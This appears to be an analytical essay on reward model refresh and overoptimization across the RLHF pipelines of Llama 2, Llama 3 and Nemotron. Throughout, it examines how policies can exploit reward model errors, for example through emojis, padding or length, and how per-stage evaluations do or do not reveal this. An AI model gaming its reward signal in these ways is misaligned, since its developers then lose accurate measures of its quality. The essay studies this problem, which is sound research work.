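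The discriminators did fail on unfamiliar samples. One of them, trained on text sampled at temperature 1, gave new text sampled the same way an average 23% probability of being human. When the same generator wrote at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next word, the average rose to 76%, close to the 79% the discriminator gave human writing. But only the sampling had changed, and the generator had no further training. Scialom and colleagues also tested discriminators on text from the generator one epoch earlier in training, and the probabilities rose by only eight or nine points. Meta, however, was concerned about text from a newer policy, not an older one.

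Meta held out 1,000 examples from every batch as test data, so it could have measured the decay directly, but it published the final reward models' accuracy only on the pooled test sets. The helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 63.2% of the time on Meta's helpfulness data, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 prompted to pick the better answer. The same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, both older public datasets.

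A week-by-week fall in accuracy would not have been enough to show decay. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose dramatically over the batches, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to better policies producing two good responses. Such pairs are hard for any reward model:

| Annotators' rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
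| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Suppose these four groups make up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of an early batch, and 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% of a late one. Average accuracy then falls from 65.6% to 62.0%, even though the reward model's accuracy within each group is unchanged. To measure decay, Meta would have had to test an old and a new reward model on the same new pairs, which Anthropic didn't do either.

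Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, ran a test of this kind, mostly on small artificial tasks with a known reward. In one, the policy earned a point for each of 30 common words it included in a 50-word response. A reward model trained once, on 50,000 comparisons, usually became less accurate on the policy's current responses during training, and at some points its accuracy was only about 50%, the level of chance. The researchers also trained reward models on 1,600 initial comparisons and updated them with 1,000 to 4,000 more from the changing policy. These stayed above chance and sometimes improved, despite being trained on far fewer comparisons in total.

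That is good evidence that decay can happen and that a few fresh labels can counter it. But most of these policies had only 125 million parameters, and their rewards were much simpler than human preferences. Singhal and colleagues also tried a more realistic chat task, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a strong reward model in place of people. Updating helped early in training on that task, but less than it had on the simpler ones.

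### More data and newer data

Meta's batches of comparisons grew almost every week, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The final four batches contain 55% of the 1,418,091 comparisons. The table shows selected batches.

| Batch | New comparisons | Total so far | New batch as share of total | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 41% | 183 |
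| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 30% | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 21% | 230 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 19% | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% | 259 |

These were substantial updates. Even in the last weeks, the new batch made up nearly a fifth of Meta's own data, while an average week at Anthropic had added less than 5%. But Meta's reward models also trained on public datasets, so the new batch was a smaller share of the whole mixture.

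The rapid growth also makes the results hard to interpret. A reward model trained after week 14 used more than twice as many of Meta's comparisons as one trained after week 10, including comparisons of responses from newer policies. Either difference could explain an improvement in accuracy. Meta's scaling curves have the same problem. Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset, and accuracy rose with both model size and data without levelling off. They took this as a sign that more annotation would help. But they added data in the order Meta had collected it, so each step along the curve brought newer responses as well as more data.

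Meta could have separated the two effects with the data it had. Its first eight batches contained 375,729 comparisons, and its last two contained 460,237. It could have trained one reward model on the first eight batches and another on an equal number of comparisons from the last two, then tested both on held-out pairs from the last batch. This would resemble Anthropic's equal-data comparison, but with reward model accuracy as the outcome.

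Even that test would leave other differences between early and late batches. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move to harder ones. It also added annotators, and the existing ones became more experienced. Touvron and colleagues write that they deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations over time, although the average number of turns fell from 4.4 to 3.6 and then rose to 4.3. A reward model trained on late batches would have learned from harder prompts and more experienced annotators, as well as from newer policies.

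Responses also became about 60% longer over the 14 batches. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) uses longer outputs as an example of how RLHF moves a policy away from its reward model's training data. In the simulated setting it cites, PPO raised the average length from 278 to 637 (the paper gives the first number in characters and the second in tokens, presumably by mistake). A reward model trained only on Meta's first batches would have had few examples as long as the later responses. Some of the increase may have come from harder prompts that called for longer answers, rather than from optimization.

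There is a theoretical reason to think that more old data can't fully replace new data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that isn't flexible enough to represent human preferences exactly. Such a model has to accept some errors, and training puts them where they cost least, which is mostly on responses that the old policy rarely wrote. Let θ° be the weights that minimize the loss on comparisons from the old policy, and θ* the weights that minimize it on comparisons from the new one. By definition,

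loss on the new policy's comparisons at θ° ≥ the same loss at θ*

As the developer collects more labels on the old policy's responses, the trained reward model approaches θ°, so no number of these labels removes a gap between the two sides. If the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, the gap would disappear with unlimited data, because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

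Ackermann and colleagues also show that a developer can recover some of the benefit without new labels. They multiply the loss on each old comparison by how much more likely the new policy is to write that pair of responses:

weight = [π_new(chosen) · π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected)]

Retraining with these weights gave better policies than standard PPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task, so one effect of fresh data is to change which kinds of response the reward model learns most about. But the weights can become enormous. If the new policy is 1,000 times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, that pair counts a million times as much as before. The researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as many comparisons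 to keep the same bound. Once a policy has moved far from the old one, labeling its new responses may be the only practical way to learn about them.

None of this shows how much freshness mattered for Meta, and outsiders couldn't easily find out. When Llama 2 was released, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, an analysis in Nathan Lambert's newsletter, reported no sign that Meta would publish its reward models or preference data. It estimated that the data would have cost about $25 million at market rates, or nearly $18 per comparison.

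### Progress against ChatGPT

Meta mostly used its latest reward models to choose between candidate policies in each round, since human evaluation was slower and more expensive. It tracked progress across versions by comparing each version's responses with ChatGPT's, using its own reward models as judges and then GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. Human raters later compared the finished models with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts.

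| Judge | Prompts | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 for safety and 584 for helpfulness | Win rate above 50% on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same | Win rate above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn, on helpfulness | 70B model: 36% wins, 31.5% ties |

The first judge, Meta's own reward models, is the least informative because Meta had trained the policies to score well on them. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may favor Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller advantage than the reward models did, and people gave it a smaller advantage than GPT-4 did. The implied loss rate in the human evaluation is 32.5%, so Llama 2-Chat won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

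One would expect this ordering if the policy had learned to exploit its reward model to some extent, but it could also arise without overoptimization. The human evaluation used different prompts, GPT-4 may favor some of the same traits in responses that the reward models score highly, and noise in people's choices moves a win rate closer to 50%.

The raters found this comparison difficult. Three of them judged each pair, and Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared, and was toward the lower end for Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT. Agreement on safety, where raters judged Llama 2-Chat's responses for violations, averaged 0.92.

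With more than 4,000 prompts, random error in the 53% figure is only about two percentage points either way, treating the prompts as independent. Meta's choices in setting up the test mattered more. Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, an opening instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. When ChatGPT ran without it, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. The test prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks. The 70B model therefore seems to have been roughly level with the ChatGPT of March 2023 on everyday requests.

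The published human evaluation covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show how much each round contributed. Meta also had human judgments from weekly comparisons between each new version and its predecessor, but Touvron and colleagues don't report the win rates. Those would have shown whether people's preference for the new versions matched the gains in the reward models' scores.

One human measurement covers several stages of development. Teams of testers tried to provoke unsafe answers, and Meta counted how many successful prompts each person wrote per hour. For the 7B model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The measure doesn't depend on a reward model. But Meta also trained on the testers' findings and made other safety changes, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the updated reward model.

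Meta also changed more than the reward model between policies. After V3, it introduced a method to make the assistant remember instructions over a long conversation, and began drawing training responses from a wider set of versions. After V4, it added PPO. So V5 would probably have improved on V3 even if the reward models had stayed the same.

### A second reward model as a check

Touvron and colleagues knew that a rising reward score could stop reflecting human preferences. As a safeguard, they also scored the policies with a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of public preference datasets. Anthropic had similarly used a held-out reward model to watch for diverging scores. Meta's researchers had "not yet observed any such divergence" and hypothesized that the iterative updates might be helping to prevent it.

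Meta's second model had learned from other people's labels on other models' responses, so it was less likely than Anthropic's to share errors caused by one group of annotators. Like Anthropic's pair, it and Meta's main reward models could still have shared some errors, because the main models' training data also included public datasets. All of them may also have started from related pretrained models, which Touvron and colleagues don't specify.

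Touvron and colleagues also don't report how accurate the second model was on Llama 2-Chat's responses. Nor do they give its scores for each version or say how large a gap they would have counted as divergence. Two publicly available reward models predicted the choices in Meta's helpfulness data only 53% and 54% of the time. Averaging a weak model's scores over many prompts can still reveal a large change, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

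The result also seems at odds with Meta's reason for collecting new labels. The second model was trained only on public data, which did not include Llama 2-Chat's responses. If reward models quickly become inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, its scores should have become unreliable as the policies changed. Yet they apparently kept agreeing with the updated models' scores. One explanation is that a reward model fails mainly when a policy is trained against it, because training favors responses that the model scores too highly. No policy was trained against the second model. It is also possible that accuracy declined less than Meta feared, or that both models were making the same mistakes.

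The check also had no control. To learn whether the updates prevented divergence, Meta would have needed to train some later policies against an early reward model and see whether their scores diverged. Without that comparison, the policies may not have been trained hard enough to cause divergence even against an early reward model. Choosing the best of 100 responses, the most that Meta plotted, moves the output distribution by only 3.6 nats at most, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling.

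Repeated rounds can add up, however. If V2 perfectly imitated the best of 100 responses from V1, and V3 did the same with V2, then under an unchanged reward model a typical V3 response would be the best of 10,000 from V1. Another round would make it the best of a million, and the limit on the divergence would rise to 12.8 nats. Real fine-tuning doesn't imitate perfectly, and Meta doesn't say how many samples it used in training. Still, without the updates, four rounds might well have been enough to exploit the reward model.

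PPO optimized the final version harder against the reward model. Meta ran it for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 samples each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 samples. In Anthropic's test, two reward models had begun to disagree after about 150,000 samples, but the setups differ too much for a close comparison. Meta also used a KL penalty and stopped training early based on results on held-out prompts. These measures could explain the lack of divergence as easily as the reward model updates could.

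The hypothesis is still plausible. New labels made up a large part of Meta's data every week, and some compared the newest policy with an older one. Singhal and colleagues found that updated reward models stayed accurate where fixed ones failed. Human raters also found the final model competitive with ChatGPT, which would be unlikely if five rounds of training had badly overoptimized it.

Developers also work in rounds for reasons unrelated to overoptimization. Lambert argued in a later issue of Interconnects that multiple rounds are probably "mostly a practicality", because annotation companies deliver data in batches and small training runs reduce the risk of a bad final result. He adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the need for labels on the current policy's responses "is not well documented", although reports such as Meta's are consistent with it. Scialom told Latent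 Space that nobody had published how many annotations to collect or how often to retrain, so his team at Meta had to work it out themselves in a short time.

### The rhymes that V3 lost

The clearest failure that Meta reports between versions is that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing rhyming poems. The reward scores didn't show this problem, which the researchers noticed by reading V3's output. Up to V3, they fine-tuned each policy only on responses from the version before it, so V3 learned from V2's responses alone. The policies kept improving overall, but some abilities got worse.

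Meta's reuse of data may help explain this. Its reward models trained on comparisons from every earlier batch, but its policies trained only on the latest version's responses. If V2 seldom wrote good rhymes, V3 had few to learn from, even if the reward model scored them highly. If 2% of V2's poems rhymed well, a set of 20 samples would contain at least one good rhyme only a third of the time. V3 would then learn from that poem only if the reward model scored it above the other 19, which might be better in other ways. A small loss in one version could therefore grow in the next.

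New labels can't easily repair such a loss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that reward model errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. Annotators who see two poems that don't rhyme can't teach the reward model that rhyming is better. Meta gained some protection by using several model variants and temperatures, and by making comparisons with the previous version.

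Meta's solution, from V4 on, was to add the best responses from all earlier versions, including those used for V1 and V2, to the policy's training data. Scialom and colleagues had done something similar with discriminators, replacing 1% of the training examples with older samples so that the discriminator would stay accurate on them. Older data remains useful in a process designed around new data because it includes examples of what the latest policy no longer produces.

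Touvron and colleagues write that the change brought considerable improvements and dealt with the problem, but they give no figures. They don't report how often each version's poems rhymed, or compare V4 with a version trained only on V3's responses. It is also unclear whether they rescored the older responses with the newest reward model. If they kept the original scores, responses that had scored highly by exploiting an early reward model could have returned to the training data along with the rhyming poems.

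## What did the reward model do in Llama 3's six rounds?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which Meta post-trained in six rounds. Meta fully refreshed the reward model in each round, collecting new human preferences and retraining it, but used it only to select and filter training examples. Each round ended with DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. A year earlier, Meta had trained the last version of Llama 2-Chat directly against its reward models with PPO. Llama 3 is a weaker test of refresh than a PPO-trained model would be, because selecting examples exploits a reward model's errors less than PPO does.

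### One round

After each round, Meta deployed several models that had been trained on different data mixes and sometimes with different recipes. Annotators compared responses from two of these models and rated how much better the preferred one was on a four-level scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For some prompts, they also improved the preferred response, either by editing it or by giving the model feedback to revise it. This produced three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last.

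Edits can create comparisons that no policy would have produced, such as a padded answer paired with the same answer without the padding. Meta doesn't say what share of its comparisons included an edit.

Meta then trained a reward model, starting from the pre-trained language model, on all the preference data it had so far. It dropped Llama 2's margin term, which had brought diminishing improvements as the data grew. For each annotation prompt, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 responses with the latest policy, usually the best checkpoint from the previous round or the best one for a particular skill, and kept the response the reward model scored highest. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these responses, together with synthetic data and a little human-curated data, and then ran DPO on the latest preference batches.

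The reward model's influence on the fine-tuning data varied by subject. Only 18.8% of the multilingual data came from rejection sampling. For tool use, Meta skipped rejection sampling because it saw no gains on its benchmarks. Some of the coding responses that the reward model chose contained bugs, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade them for correctness and style. At first, keeping only responses with perfect scores lowered benchmark results because it removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed.

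### Old labels for the reward model, new ones for DPO

Meta used only the latest preference batches for DPO so that the training data would better match the policy it was optimizing. It trained the reward model on all the preference data, following Llama 2, and gave no further reason. A good one is that DPO and reward model training use comparisons differently.

If annotators preferred a clear answer to a rambling one in round one, a reward model can still learn from that choice in round six, even if the current policy would write neither. Old comparisons also help preserve past corrections. If labels from round three stopped the reward model from favoring padding, a reward model trained without them could start favoring it again.

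DPO instead changes how likely the policy is to write the responses in the pair. Suppose an old pair contains responses of quality 3 and 5, while the current policy usually writes responses of quality 8. Making the quality-5 response more likely relative to the quality-3 response does little to improve what the policy now writes. Meta's version of DPO also adds a term, weighted at 0.2, that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response. With this old pair, that term would pull the policy back toward a response of quality 5.

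For both the reward model and DPO, Meta discarded pairs in which annotators rated the winner only slightly or marginally better. Llama 2's reward model had performed poorly on such pairs, and many of their labels were probably noise. Better policies produce more near-equal pairs, so the filter tends to leave fewer usable comparisons from each batch as the policy improves. Meta made its prompts more complex after each round, which may have offset some of this loss.

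The filter also made the reward model's training data less like the comparisons it had to make in rejection sampling. The reward model trained on clear differences between responses from two different models, but in rejection sampling it chose among up to 30 responses from one model, many of them probably similar. Meta's account of post-training gives no accuracy figure for either kind of comparison.

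### How much pressure did selection apply?

Choosing the best of 10 responses moves the output distribution by at most 1.4 nats, according to the best-of-n formula, and choosing the best of 30 moves it by at most 2.4. Both figures are far below those for Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies, though the methods aren't directly comparable.

A small divergence can still spread an unwanted trait quickly. Suppose that 5% of a policy's responses have the trait, such as a string of emojis, and that the reward model always ranks those responses first. The chance that the top-ranked of n samples has the trait is then 1 − 0.95^n.

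| | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum KL divergence from one selection | 1.4 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Winners with the trait | 40% | 79% |
| Maximum KL divergence after six selections by an unchanged reward model | 12.8 nats | 19.4 nats |

The last row assumes that each new policy imitates the winners perfectly, as in the calculation for Llama 2, so six selections from 10 or 30 responses are equivalent to choosing the best of a million (10^6) or 729 million (30^6). The trait would spread even faster than one would expect from the divergence. After one selection from 10, 40% of the new policy's responses would have it, and after a second, more than 99% of the winners would.

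Retraining the reward model on new labels can limit how many times selection reinforces an error. If the labels correct the error after one round, selection has favored it only once. But if annotators also favor emojis, retraining won't correct the reward model's bias toward them, and all six rounds of selection can reinforce it.

Real fine-tuning can have a weaker or stronger effect than perfect imitation. Meta mixed the winners with other data, which dilutes their influence, and restarted from the pre-trained model each round, so a habit could carry over only through the training data. But a model fine-tuned on winners may generalize a trait to prompts where the reward model never selected for it. Meta also used the reward model's scores to filter examples for quality, which adds some selection not included in the formula.

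DPO is the largest omission from these figures. Its implied reward for a response is β times the log ratio of the response's probability after DPO to its probability before, and Meta set β to 0.1. A reward gap of 1 between two responses therefore requires their log ratios to differby 10, which makes the better response about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely relative to the worse one as it was before. This ratio isn't a KL divergence, and Meta doesn't report one, but DPO could well have moved the policy much farther than selection did.

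DPO trained the policy directly on people's choices, so this step couldn't exploit errors in the reward model, though it could still exploit flaws in the choices. If annotators tended to pick the friendlier of two wrong answers, DPO would have made the policy friendlier but no more accurate.

### Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no scores for this comparison. It also describes reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale.

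A member of the post-training team, quoted by Interconnects, said that the simple loop also let people work on coding, math and other skills separately and feed their data into the same process. Lambert thought that PPO-like methods could ultimately perform better and that teams chose their algorithms mostly for simplicity. Meta doesn't mention overoptimization among its reasons for choosing DPO, although replacing PPO with DPO probably reduced the risk of the policy exploiting the reward model.

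*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, a set of course notes from the RLHF Book, says that Llama 3's reward model "only filters", which is accurate as a contrast with PPO. But the emoji example shows that repeated filtering can optimize strongly when nobody corrects the filter.

### Emojis, apologies and conflicting scores

In the early rounds, Meta's training data contained too many emojis and exclamation points, and its tone was overly apologetic. Meta wrote rules to remove or modify the affected examples, and limited the proportion containing phrases such as "I'm sorry".

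The report doesn't attribute these patterns to the reward model. It says only that most of the training data was model-generated and needed careful cleaning. The reward model may have favored emojis, but annotators may also have liked them, or the models that wrote the synthetic data may have overused them. Meta could have compared how often emojis appeared in all 10 to 30 samples for each prompt with how often they appeared in the samples the reward model selected. A much higher rate in the selected samples would have suggested that the reward model favored emojis, while similarly high rates in both would have meant that the policy already overused them, for whatever reason.

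Cleaning the data by rule fixes the policy's behavior but may not fix the reward model. It can also make the reward model less likely to be corrected later, because annotators can't mark down emojis that the policy no longer writes, and the rule then has to stay in place.

Meta's quality filter gives another hint that the reward model's scores were imperfect. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter, or if a Llama 3 checkpoint, prompted to grade it, gave it full marks. For general English prompts, the checkpoint graded accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two ratings had "high disagreement rates", which Meta doesn't quantify.

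Disagreement between the reward model and Llama 3 doesn't show which rating was wrong, and some of it may have come from the cutoffs for counting an example as good. If the reward model's cutoff selected the top 25% of examples and Llama 3 gave full marks to 60%, the two would disagree on at least 35% even if they ranked every example in the same order. Still, the ratings differed enough that combining them identified more of the good examples in an internal test set than using either alone.

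Meta kept any example that either the reward model or Llama 3 rated highly enough. This was a sensible way to find good examples, but a response that the reward model overrated could stay in the data even when Llama 3 graded it poorly. Requiring examples to pass both tests would have made Llama 3's rating a check on the reward model's, but it would also have discarded more good examples.

### Six rounds and one set of results

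Meta writes that Llama 3 improved after each round, but its sections on post-training and on evaluating the finished language models give no results for any single round. They don't include a comparison of the policies from successive rounds, a test of an old reward model on new responses, or a comparison of reward scores with human judgments over time. They also don't mention a check like Llama 2's, which used a second reward model to detect diverging scores.

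Meta also doesn't report how many comparisons it collected, in total or in each round, so we can't tell whether new labels made up half of the reward model's data in the last round or a twentieth. It does report that 82% of the comparisons were on general English prompts and 7% on coding. Interconnects guessed, partly from rumors, that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data.

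The final human evaluation was well designed for comparing Llama 3 with its rivals. Annotators judged the 405-billion-parameter model against three competitors on about 7,000 prompts that the modeling teams couldn't see. Llama 3 was roughly level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and it won in some areas and lost in others against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because people judged the responses, a policy that had only learned to get high scores from its reward model should have done poorly.

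The evaluation is therefore evidence against severe overoptimization in the finished model. It can't show whether quality peaked in round four and slipped afterward. Nor can it show what retraining the reward model contributed, because Meta didn't train a comparison model against a fixed reward model. Much of Llama 3's strength probably came from pre-training, which used almost 50 times as much compute as it did for the largest Llama 2 model.

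Some of the same things that influence a reward model also influence human judges. Meta found that tone, structure and verbosity heavily affected its human evaluation results, and says it was optimizing for these in post-training. A higher win rate could therefore come partly from a more appealing style.

Comparing each round's policy with its predecessor on the same prompts would have taken about 35,000 judgments, or 2.5% as many comparisons as Meta had collected for Llama 2. The increasing complexity of the annotation prompts wouldn't distort such a test, as it would reward model accuracy on each new batch. Meta may have done something similar internally.

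### What Meta has disclosed since

Meta changed the recipe again for Llama 4. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public disclosures, lists the same stages. Meta had found that too much fine-tuning and DPO limited how much the model explored during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and math.

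During the online stage, Meta alternated between training the model and using it to discard prompts that had become too easy. The set of prompts therefore changed as the policy improved, and online training also generates new responses as it goes. But the announcement doesn't mention a reward model, so it is unclear whether whatever judged the responses also changed. For math and coding, Meta may have relied largely on verifiable rewards, which come from checks with a definite answer and don't need new preference labels.

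Meta also published little detail about reward models for the Muse models, which followed Llama. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plots accuracy rising smoothly during reinforcement learning, both on training tasks and on tasks the model hadn't seen. Llama 3's report lacks this kind of curve, but the curve measures success on tasks, so it can't show whether a learned reward model kept matching human preferences. When Meta released the weights in October, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentioned additional safety post-training without describing it.

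The most informative of these documents, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu and colleagues, 2026), describes a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model that Meta trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs. The model's reinforcement learning stage used reward models as well as verifiers and measures of task success, so Meta was still using learned rewards. The paper doesn't describe any retraining of those reward models.

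Meta took the smaller model's training examples from several of Muse Spark's reinforcement learning runs, including RLHF runs. It kept examples whose reward exceeded a threshold and favored those from later checkpoints, which reflected a more developed policy. In an RLHF run, however, late, high-scoring responses are also the most likely to show overoptimization. Meta removed malformed examples and leftover grader output, but a well-formed response that scored highly only because of a flaw in the reward model could have passed these filters.

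## Did Nemotron and Tülu 3 refresh a reward model at all?

Neither Nemotron-4 340B nor Tülu 3, two open projects from 2024, describes refreshing a reward model between rounds. Nvidia ran three iterations of Nemotron's final preference training with one reward model. The nonprofit Ai2 ran a single round of preference training for Tülu 3, on labels from a model judge. Both projects reported much more than Meta, which collected new human labels in each of Llama 3's six rounds but published almost no results from individual rounds. Nvidia released Nemotron together with its reward model and the human labels behind it, and Ai2 released Tülu 3 with its data, its code and a checkpoint from each stage.

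### One reward model with several jobs

Nvidia trained its reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-annotated examples. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the researchers replaced the language model's output layer with a linear layer that predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The overall reward is a weighted sum of these five ratings. The researchers found that this method separated real helpfulness from mere length better than the usual pairwise training. A developer can also change the weight on verbosity without collecting new labels.

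Nvidia's reward model picked the better of two responses 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, the best result at its release. On a group of older preference datasets, it was right 67.4% of the time, while a Cohere model reached 78.2%. Nvidia thinks this is probably because its model had not been trained on those datasets. If so, even a very good reward model was much less accurate on unfamiliar comparisons, which is the weakness that refreshing is supposed to address.

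For its early preference datasets, Nvidia prompted a language model to compare two responses, asked again with the order reversed, and kept the pair only if the answers agreed. Partway through the project, it switched to the reward model, because on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons the reward model was right 87% of the time and prompted judges only 54%. The switch improved the labels, but it didn't refresh the reward model, since Nvidia doesn't describe collecting further human labels on the outputs of policies trained with the new judge.

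The model writing the responses did change. Nvidia began with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, and used its outputs to train an early version of Nemotron, which then generated better data for the next version. Pretraining was still running, so each new version also started from a stronger base model. Nvidia credits both the data and the base model for the improvement, but the design can't separate their effects.

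Over 98% of Nemotron's fine-tuning data was synthetic, and the reward model influenced most of it. The reward model filtered the dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, ranked most of the preference pairs, selected DPO pairs whose preferred response was good, and supplied the reward gap used in the last stage. For math problems and instructions that a program could check, Nvidia instead ranked responses by correctness. Elsewhere, errors in the reward model could enter the policy at several points. Nemotron's DPO could learn these errors directly because it mostly used the reward model's choices, whereas Llama 3's DPO had avoided reward model errors by using people's choices.

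### How RPO limits overfitting

Nvidia fine-tuned the policy on about 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 examples of mixed tasks. It then ran DPO on 160,000 pairs and saw two problems. The probabilities of both responses in a pair tended to fall as the gap between them grew, even when the preferred response was good. Longer training also tended to raise the score on one benchmark while lowering it on another.

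DPO uses only the order of the two responses. A pair in which one answer is slightly better therefore gets the same treatment as a pair in which one answer is terrible, and the policy may unlearn a perfectly good response because it came second. Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) uses the size of the gap as well. Let a be the gap that the policy implies and b the gap that the reward model gives:

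a = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

b = η · [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and η, which Nvidia set to 1, scales the reward. The loss is

loss = σ(b) log[σ(b) / σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a))]

This is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with probability σ(b) and one with probability σ(a). It is zero when a = b. Each pair pushes a upward with strength σ(b) − σ(a), which becomes negative once the policy's gap is larger than the reward model's. DPO is the special case in which b is infinite, so the strength is 1 − σ(a), which never reaches zero.

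| Policy's current gap a | DPO's push | RPO's push if b = 0.5 | RPO's push if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0.03 |

When two responses are nearly tied, RPO stops at a gap of 0.5 and pulls the policy back if the gap grows larger. When one response is clearly better, RPO behaves almost like DPO.

This protects against overfitting to the ranking within each pair, but not against errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a padded answer by four points, RPO trains the policy to favor that answer by four points too, whereas DPO uses only the fact that the padded answer won.

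### What changed over three iterations

Nvidia ran three iterations of RPO, each starting from the previous checkpoint and using it as the new reference policy. The report describes one dataset of 300,000 pairs for this stage and mentions neither new responses nor a retrained reward model between iterations. Nvidia may have regenerated some responses without reporting it, but the documented changes are to the policy and its reference. This is less than response refresh, which would have given the reward model new outputs to score.

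Moving the reference policy between iterations increases the optimization pressure. Suppose that a pair of responses has a reward gap of 0.5 and β is 0.1. If training matches the target exactly, the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's grows by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The next iteration uses the new policy as its reference, so the same gap multiplies the ratio by 148 again. After three iterations the ratio has grown by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million, the same as the target for a single iteration with β a third as large.

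So repeating RPO with an unchanged reward model is roughly equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. Real training falls short of these targets, and Nvidia added a small term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses. But nothing in the procedure corrects the reward model as each round optimizes the policy harder against it.

Unlike Meta, Nvidia published results for every stage:

| Test | Code fine-tuning | General fine-tuning | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
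|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (whole prompts followed) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report says that "the model keeps improving with additional RPO iterations". Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did rise with each iteration, though MMLU rose by only 0.1 points each time. IFEval stopped rising after the second iteration. HumanEval fell and then recovered, but it has only 164 problems, so the model solved four fewer problems and then eight more.

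Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, including 16.5 of the 18.2 points gained on IFEval and nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench. In that iteration, Nvidia changed the loss, almost doubled the number of pairs, and relaxed its filter on the chosen responses. A program had checked the responses to many instruction-following prompts, so some of the IFEval gain may have come from those checks and not from the reward model. Running DPO again on the same 300,000 pairs would have shown how much RPO contributed.

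MT-Bench is the only test in the table that measures the quality of open-ended responses, which the reward model is meant to approximate. Its score fell slightly in the third iteration, which mild overoptimization or noise could explain. The other tests have answers that a program can check, so their scores could keep rising even if the policy's prose got worse.

Human annotators judged only the final model, comparing its responses to 136 prompts with those of GPT-4-1106-preview. Nemotron won 28.19% of the comparisons, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%. These percentages fit 408 judgments, or three per prompt, with 115 wins and 103 losses. A difference of 12 could easily be due to chance, so the two models were about level. Annotators also called 20% of Nemotron's responses too long, compared with 26% of GPT-4's, which is mildly reassuring because excess length is the best-known way to exploit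 a reward model. These results don't show whether the second and third iterations helped, because the earlier checkpoints weren't rated in the same way.

### Nvidia's own test of the method

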